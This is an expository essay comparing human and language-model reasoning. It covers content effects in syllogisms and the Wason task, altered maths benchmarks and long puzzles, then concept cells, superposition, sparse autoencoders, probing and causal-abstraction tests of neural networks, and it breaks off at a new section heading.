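### Logic problems with believable and unbelievable content

Suppose all students read, and some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and few people think it does. If the second premise is instead that some people who read write essays, many people will accept that some students write essays, although the argument has the same invalid form. Psychologists call this a content effect. It is awkward for the view that people reason by manipulating symbols according to their form, because such a process should respond only to form.

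Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new versions of three kinds of logic problem for *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They gave them to several language models and, in 2023, to nearly 1,000 people. The easiest problems were sentences to complete, such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are…". People and models both did well on these, and the absurd content made little difference. On syllogisms like the one about students, both were much more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

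The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct cards are D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

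Lampinen and colleagues had both people and models choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, the human participants did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better on realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

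Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 later models on 160 syllogisms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100% right when logic and believability agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, got 82.0% and 35.2% respectively. The study did not include people, so the human figures below come from other experiments.

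| Task | Errors by people | Errors by models |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict | About 90% on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, in a 1983 experiment | 1.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, on a mixture of conflicting arguments |
| Wason task with an arbitrary rule | More than 50% for mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians | Fewer than the 83% expected from guessing, for two of the larger models that Lampinen and colleagues tested |

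The large gap for Llama may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues included nonsense versions of every argument, with words like "blargs" and "zimons", and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Valid arguments about blargs therefore went into the conflicting group, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflicting arguments are valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 others. A program that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the group without conflict and 26% on the conflicting group, which is close to Llama's results. This objection does not apply to Gemini, because a habit of calling arguments invalid could not produce its 98.6%.

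Content effects are therefore not a fixed property of language models, though they are widespread. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies that found them in multiple-choice syllogisms and in several rules of propositional logic. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in people and models alike. They also point out that a model could learn content effects either by copying the mistakes in text that people wrote or by learning that believable statements are usually the right ones to predict. If it copies the mistakes, its resemblance to people is weak evidence about how either of them reasons. When they erred on the Wason task, however, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, whereas models more often picked a card like the F, to which the rule does not apply.

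### How systematic are people?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on people being systematic. The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* reports that adults who have just learned something new may agree with the systematic generalisation only 70–90% of the time. Its author once taught people basic group theory through examples and then asked them about the general rules. They performed near chance, and almost nobody gave consistently correct answers. According to the essay, manipulating symbols is a skill that people acquire with effort, and written equations are useful because people are so unreliable without them.

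Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply, as they did about nested sentences, that limits of memory and attention keep people from applying a rule they have. The Wason results give this some support, since slower participants did better. But Griffiths and colleagues suggest that similar limits may explain some of the failures of networks on long inputs. Anyone who explains people's errors this way has to consider the same explanation for machines, and in both cases should be able to say what would remove the error, because otherwise no failure could count as evidence against having the rule.

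### School problems with irrelevant details

The best-known evidence that language models lack real reasoning comes from altered versions of familiar problems. GSM8K is a widely used collection of primary-school maths questions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. The steps to the solution stayed the same, so a system that had learned them should do about equally well on every version.

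Many models' scores varied across sets of questions with altered names and numbers. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small open models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 did unusually well on the original questions compared with the altered ones, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, scored only negligibly lower on the altered questions.

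Models did even worse when a question included a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for the worst-affected model, and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data, in which a number mentioned late in a question is usually needed for the calculation.

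*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant details were never released, so the experimenters had Opus write new ones. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 check whether each added detail was irrelevant, and it passed only 117 of 945. One rejected detail was that the goods had cost €12 each last month, which gives the reader two prices to choose from. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

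This seriously challenges the 2024 conclusion. Improvements in models don't explain the result, because the version of GPT-4o from the time of the original study also coped with the details that passed the check. Many of the supposed errors seem to have been reasonable readings of unclear questions. Still, the rerun used language models to write the details and decide which were fair, so the check may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. A second checker kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed on borderline cases, although the drop disappeared with either. The kiwi problem is also hard to excuse as unclear, because small kiwis still count towards the total. It would help to give the same questions to schoolchildren.

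### Long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

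Accuracy on all four puzzles fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks, but models began to fail at around 8. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Models that reasoned at length solved larger puzzles than versions that didn't, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, didn't help, which looks like a direct failure to follow a rule.

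Lawsen (2025) raised three objections of uneven strength in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the model Claude Opus. The first concerns a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing for not finding one. The objection is decisive for those cases, but it does not apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

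The second objection is about length. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks at most. But he acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 disks, well within that limit. He argues that they chose to stop, and some did write that they were cutting the list short to avoid making it too long.

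Small slips could also explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right in a row with probability *pᵀ*. An 8-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, so one wrong token in about 3,700 would spoil half of the attempts. If so, the model has the rule and applies it with a low error rate, which is roughly what limitivists expect. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, and a constant error rate shouldn't depend on the number of disks.

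Lawsen's last objection is that models succeed when they can answer in another form. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. This shows that they could state the procedure. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they may have seen the program many times. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains why models did much better on the Tower of Hanoi than on the river puzzle, whose larger versions are rarer on the web.

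The collapse was found in models from early 2025, so it can't show a fixed limit on reasoning in their successors, which have since helped settle long-open mathematical problems. Neither paper compares the models with people, few of whom could recite 255 moves without a mistake.

### Tests the models may have practised for

Altered problems are meant to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, but the alterations can require other knowledge or skills. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a similar case in tests of whether a model can track what other people believe. In the standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass this version, but it often failed when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Other researchers later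 found that many such errors disappeared once the question stated that people can see into a transparent bag, which means the altered test had measured knowledge about bags as well as the ability to track beliefs.

Language models learn from symbolic material, including programs and mathematics, and developers use symbolic checkers to reward correct reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues note that all the networks in their argument learned from data generated by symbolic systems, and they count natural language as one such system. A network may have to be trained on symbols to behave systematically, even if it uses none internally. Children also encounter symbols, especially at school, but they don't learn from millions of computer programs. So the success of language models doesn't show that a mind could become systematic without exposure to symbols.

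Even a clean test does not show how a system produced its answers. Vegner and colleagues cite work arguing that simple modelling tricks can give good results on SCAN without structured representations. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging syllogisms in which a language model only translates the sentences into logical formulas, and a conventional theorem prover decides whether the argument is valid. We know this system reasons with symbols because it was designed to, but someone who saw only its verdicts could not tell it from an accurate language model working alone. The same paper cites a study that looked inside language models and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with knowledge about the world. If that is right, a model can have something like a rule and still give the wrong answer about students and essays.

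## Whether concepts sit in single units or in patterns

A system's correct answers don't show how it stores concepts, so researchers have also recorded activity inside brains and networks. The simplest thing to look for is a single unit that stands for a single concept. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientist Lettvin proposed in the 1960s that the brain contains what people still call grandmother cells, each of which responds to a familiar person, such as your grandmother.

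### What each code predicts

If the brain uses a local code, a recording from one well-chosen cell would show whether you are looking at your grandmother. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows a local code to use several cells to represent her, provided that strong firing in any one of them is good evidence that she is there. If the code is distributed, each cell takes part in the patterns for many people, so you would have to record from many cells at once.

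Damage would also affect the two codes differently. With a local code, according to *The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge* (2016), losing the cell or small cluster of cells that represents your grandmother would leave you unable to recognise her. With a distributed code, losing one unit would slightly alter the patterns for many people without erasing any of them. This difference is hard to test, because a local code with thousands of duplicate cells would also survive a small injury.

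A network seems to generalise more easily with a distributed code, which represents similar concepts with similar patterns. The network can then apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. With a local code, it needs further connections to do this.

### Selective units in networks and brains

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks the recordings support local codes more than connectionists have admitted. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), he challenges the connectionist claim that all knowledge has a distributed format, pointing out that deep networks learn units that respond selectively to meaningful categories. An earlier paper by Bowers and colleagues, cited in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), suggests that networks learn selective units because they help overcome the "superposition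 catastrophe", the ambiguity that arises when a network has to hold several items at once and their overlapping patterns add together.

The strength of this case depends on what counts as selective. By a strict standard, a unit is selective for a category only if its activity for that category never overlaps with its activity for anything else. By a looser standard, it only has to respond more to that category than to others. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a limited degree of selectivity in image-recognition networks and describes widespread confusion about what makes a unit local.

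Selective units also fit some connectionist models. Hinton's family-tree network encoded nationality mostly in one unit but represented each person as a pattern over six units. So a network can use local codes for properties and distributed codes for the individuals that have them.

Recordings from people look more like Lettvin's proposal. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures, and researchers can use the electrodes to record from neurons while the patients look at pictures. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* describes a neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people and places. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey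 and to her written and spoken name. Researchers call these concept cells because they respond to the person however she is presented.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) recorded from 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these units, 339 responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one. Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more while patients were trying to recall the right item, before its picture appeared, so this response did not depend on seeing the picture.

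Still, a selective cell may not be the only cell for its concept, and it may respond to other concepts too. Niediek and colleagues first showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, then used no more than 12 in the story the patient had to learn. They note that an unresponsive unit might have responded if the patient had seen the right picture. By the same reasoning, a cell that responded to one picture might have responded to others outside the set. The Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and the Winfrey neuron fired more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Of the 1,415 units, 659 were "multi-units", signals that mix several neurons.

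Electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons around them. If only one cell stood for Oprah Winfrey, researchers would almost never find it, yet they find concept cells fairly easily. So many cells must respond to each concept, or each cell must respond to many concepts, or both.

According to Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science*, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who reported several of these neurons, does not think they are grandmother cells as first conceived. Barwich connects them with sparse coding, in which a small set of cells represents each item. *Commentary: The Value of Failure in Science* replies that a cell can't belong to a population code if its activity already has a meaning by itself. That doesn't seem to follow, because a cell's firing can be good evidence that Aniston is in view even if it takes many cells together to distinguish her from Kudrow.

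### More features than dimensions

In large language models, units that respond to just one concept seem to be rare. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a network often has more features to represent than units. A feature here is a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activity space. When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

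Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features and two units. The activities of the two units define a point in a plane. Suppose the features are "French", "dogs" and "bridges", with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. When the activities match one feature's direction, the total is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, which is the interference. If the activities match French, for instance, the total for dogs is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU.

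| Features present | Activity of the two units | Readings for French, dogs, bridges | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are present, both come out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, which is a small example of the superposition catastrophe because no later process can distinguish them from an input with no features.

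Sharing units works well when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave French and dogs a unit each and ignored bridges would avoid interference but miss every bridge, and so go wrong on 1% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would occur together in half of all inputs, and sharing would be much less attractive.

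Small networks learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

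Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features that can be active together is more tightly limited. According to Shi and colleagues, for one linear step to accurately read every combination of active features from a layer, the layer's width must grow roughly with the square of the number active at once.

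The three-feature example also shows how damage affects such a code. If the second unit fails, the pattern for French is unchanged, but dogs and bridges end up with the same pattern, (−0.5, 0).

Elhage and colleagues think of a network with superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger network in which each feature has its own unit. On this account, a distributed code can be a local code squeezed into too few units. Unrelated features, such as French and dogs, then overlap, which causes errors. Hinton and his colleagues valued a quite different kind of overlap in 1986, where the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap because the animals are alike, and this helps the network. Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, separates two ideas within the old term "distributed representation" along these lines and argues that they have very different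 consequences for generalisation.

But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own unit and we rotate the code by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, although the features' directions are still at right angles and so do not interfere.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network's activity vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

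h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activity vector, each w is a direction and each a is a strength. One well-known piece of evidence is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Linear features would also be easy for a network to use, since a unit in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

Nobody has a list of the directions in a language model, so researchers have to estimate them from its activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activity vectors into a few parts. The procedure has five steps:

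1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity vector x for each token at one layer.
2. Feed x to a much larger set of units, called latents. Each latent multiplies x by its own weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, which gives it an activity fᵢ.
3. Rebuild the vector by multiplying each latent's direction by its activity and adding the results. Call the rebuilt vector x̂.
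4. Adjust the weights and directions to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑fᵢ. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents (taking their directions to have length 1).
5. Look at the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and name it after what they have in common.

The penalty in step 4 pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activity vector from few latents. In the example with French, dogs and bridges, most non-zero activity vectors lie on one of three lines running out from the centre. An autoencoder with a latent for each line can rebuild any of these vectors with one active latent. If its latents stood for the horizontal and vertical directions instead, it would need two active latents for dogs or bridges.

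The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, but 65% of them were never active in a test on 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variation in the originals. The researchers also compared a sample of features from a smaller autoencoder with all the model's neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. So most of the concepts they found in this model don't sit in single units.

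One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent's activity at ten times its normal maximum while the model was writing, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic also reported that turning up the latent made the model's replies focus on the bridge.

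In a similar experiment, the researchers turned up another latent, which was active on computer functions that add numbers. The model then read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and gave the answer 3. Both results show that the directions affect what the model does, which a correlation with certain passages could not show.

There is more reason to doubt the names of latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the latent is also weakly active for other landmarks and similar bridges, but argue that its strongest activity matters most to the model's behaviour. Naming the Winfrey neuron after its strongest response causes the same problem, because the name leaves out the neuron's response to Whoopi Goldberg.

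People can also find a theme where there is none. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that produced the strongest response in a single unit or along a random direction. They found one for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences.

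### Why the features are not a fixed stock of concepts

If autoencoders uncovered a fixed stock of concepts, a larger one would find every concept a smaller one found, plus those it missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes. Some latents from the larger autoencoders added information, but others only divided up what the smaller ones already represented. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an autoencoder was doubled in size, only a third of the latents stood for new concepts. A latent for punctuation might split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

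A single latent can also combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In a real model, they broke down a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

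The same penalty can cause a latent to miss some examples of its concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" can also encode that the word starts with S, so only one latent needs to activate instead of two.

These are faults in autoencoders, and they don't show that the model lacks stable features. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with exactly two underlying features. On that data, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents met the training objective better than the best dictionary of two latents. But the latents that autoencoders learn are not arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders of the same size from different starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

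Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity vectors from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, because the features they found were the common ones.

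On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or detectors were partly or wholly random. On a test of how well a verbal description predicts a latent's activity, the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87. One restriction only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of one model they tested. But versions with completely fixed random directions also did well, so a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

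Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week arranged in a two-dimensional circle inside two language models. In one of these models and a third one, copying only the circular part of the activity from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. The finding complicates the linear hypothesis but does not refute it, because a circle still lies in a flat plane and another group has shown that twelve correlated features can produce a similar one. In a counting task, a model represented the number of characters along a curve. An autoencoder breaks this curve into pieces, so no single latent stands for the count.

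Autoencoder latents have also been disappointing in practical tests. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, compared ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its replies. On a scale from 0 to 2 that also rewards fluency and following instructions, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while amplifying autoencoder latents scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) greatly improved the latents' results by choosing them more carefully, but prompting still scored higher.

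An imperfect list of concepts can still be good enough to correct a particular mistake. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions using data in which gender revealed the profession. One of the researchers then inspected 67 relevant latents and switched off 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents made no difference.

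### What a list of features leaves out

Even if an autoencoder listed the active features perfectly, the concepts it recovered would not amount to symbols. The autoencoder with six latents would list blue, red, square and circle both for a blue square next to a red circle and for a blue circle next to a red square, which is the binding problem again. The version with nine latents can distinguish the two scenes, but its latents for blue squares and blue circles share no reusable part, just as separate codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" share none.

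Concept cells also leave part of memory unexplained. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a story that linked several people and objects in a fixed order. During deep sleep, the concept cells for those items became active together again, but they did not fire in the story's order. The patients still recalled about 94% of the items correctly the next morning, so their brains must have stored the order in some other way.

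A language model may also record which concepts go together in a way that a search for individual concepts would miss. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses vectors that work like ID tags. A model could attach one arbitrary tag to both "blue" and "square" and a different tag to "red" and "circle". The tags would have no meaning of their own, so a researcher who named latents after the passages that activate them would probably dismiss them as noise. To find the tags, she would have to swap the ones on "blue" and "red" and check whether the model now describes a red square.

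## When a network counts as carrying out a symbolic procedure

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network with structured representations merely implements a symbol system. That claim has no content until someone defines "implement", because on a loose enough definition every network, and even a brick, implements a symbol system.

### Rocks, walls and adding machines

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the odd-numbered minutes "A" and those in the even-numbered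 minutes "B". Under this labelling, the rock goes through ABABABA. Other labels would make it run any other automaton that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued that his wall could be seen as running WordStar, a word processor.

Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the right state had it started in a different one or received a different input. An adding machine that has just added 2 and 3 would have answered 9 if someone had typed 4 and 5. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because it might have ended up in a state with no label if the weather had changed at 12:03.

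Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the sequence of states the program goes through. But a trace includes only the states that occurred, so it can't settle the dispute about symbols. Systematicity concerns what a system that has just processed "cats chase dogs" would do with "dogs chase cats".

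Chalmers's reply is right but, as he shows, doesn't go far enough. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives and keeps a record of all its inputs. A second, more complicated machine works out whether each number is prime, then outputs 0 anyway. The first machine's record is different for every sequence of inputs, so we can label each of its states with the state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs. If we add a dial whose settings can stand for any remaining states of the prime-tester, the labels are correct for every possible input. The first machine now counts as testing for primes, even though the person who wrote the labels did all the work of testing.

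The state of most computations has several components, such as the squares of a tape, and his remedy is to require a separate region of the physical system for each. Fake implementations are still possible in principle, but every component has to record the states of all the others. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

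Requiring components to occupy separate regions doesn't suit distributed representations, where the same units help to represent both the cats and the dogs. Chalmers suspects this condition is too strong even for ordinary computers, which can move an item around in memory. But he also shows that if any labelling of the whole system can define its components, the requirement becomes too weak. Researchers who test neural networks face the same problem.

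### Reading information out of a network

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activity vectors. They might run a language model on thousands of sentences, record the vector for each word, and train the probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information that predicts a word's part of speech.

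However, the probe may have learned the task itself, using the vectors for little more than identifying each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this in ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same in all contexts. Because these labels reflect nothing about English, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

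| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 middle units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 middle units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units memorises so well that its 97.3% score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

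Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal program for that task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probe reads a network with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about powerful probes than as a measure of what a network represents.

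Even a perfect probe shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers using three middle units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number. Given 1+2+3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. The output copies only the second unit. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's value would not change the answer.

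### Swapping states between inputs

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can change it and see what happens. Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions, in which part of the network's state for one input replaces the same part for another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. The test has four steps:

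1. Run the network on 1+2+3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4+5+6, and record its state at the place where we think it stores the sum of the first two numbers.
3. Run it on 1+2+3 again, but insert the recorded state at that place and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Work out what the supposed algorithm would do after the same change. The stored sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3, so the answer should be 12.

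The small network with the unused unit still answers 6, so it fails. If another network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and also passes the matching test for the place where it keeps the third number, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of that network. This means that each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. The test is consistent with Chalmers's point about the rock, because the result depends on what the network would do in states that it did not actually reach.

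A single swap proves little, and this one is a good example. Each number in 4+5+6 is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in 1+2+3. A network that stores the sum of the last two numbers would therefore also answer 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the state from 4+6+9 instead separates all the possibilities:

| What the inserted state contributes | Answer with the state from 4+5+6 | Answer with the state from 4+6+9 |
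|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The second number | 9 | 10 |
| The third number | 9 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's) ÷ (all swaps tested).

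Some pairs make a high score too easy to get. If the inserted state comes from 2+1+5, the stored sum is still 3 and the answer should stay at 6, so even a unit with no effect on the answer would pass. Geiger and colleagues pay special attention to pairs for which the algorithm predicts a different answer after the swap. The number of possible answers also matters, since guessing is right about half the time on a yes-or-no task.

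Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained to add perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the network holds the sum of the first two numbers was more accurate than the same hypothesis for either of the other pairs, but it was never fully accurate. The hypothesis that the network holds the sum of all three numbers scored 100% in every layer, but this is trivial, because swapping everything that determines the answer will change the answer however the network computes it.

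A score like 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm may be roughly right or may be a misleading description that often gives the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using different algorithms for different inputs. On a task with true-or-false formulas, single hypotheses fitted fewer than half of the inputs perfectly, while one combination fitted 88%. Some of this gain may come from selection, since their procedure assigns inputs to hypotheses by checking which swaps succeed. But their method gives limitivists a way to state where a symbolic description holds and how closely.

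### When no single unit holds the variable

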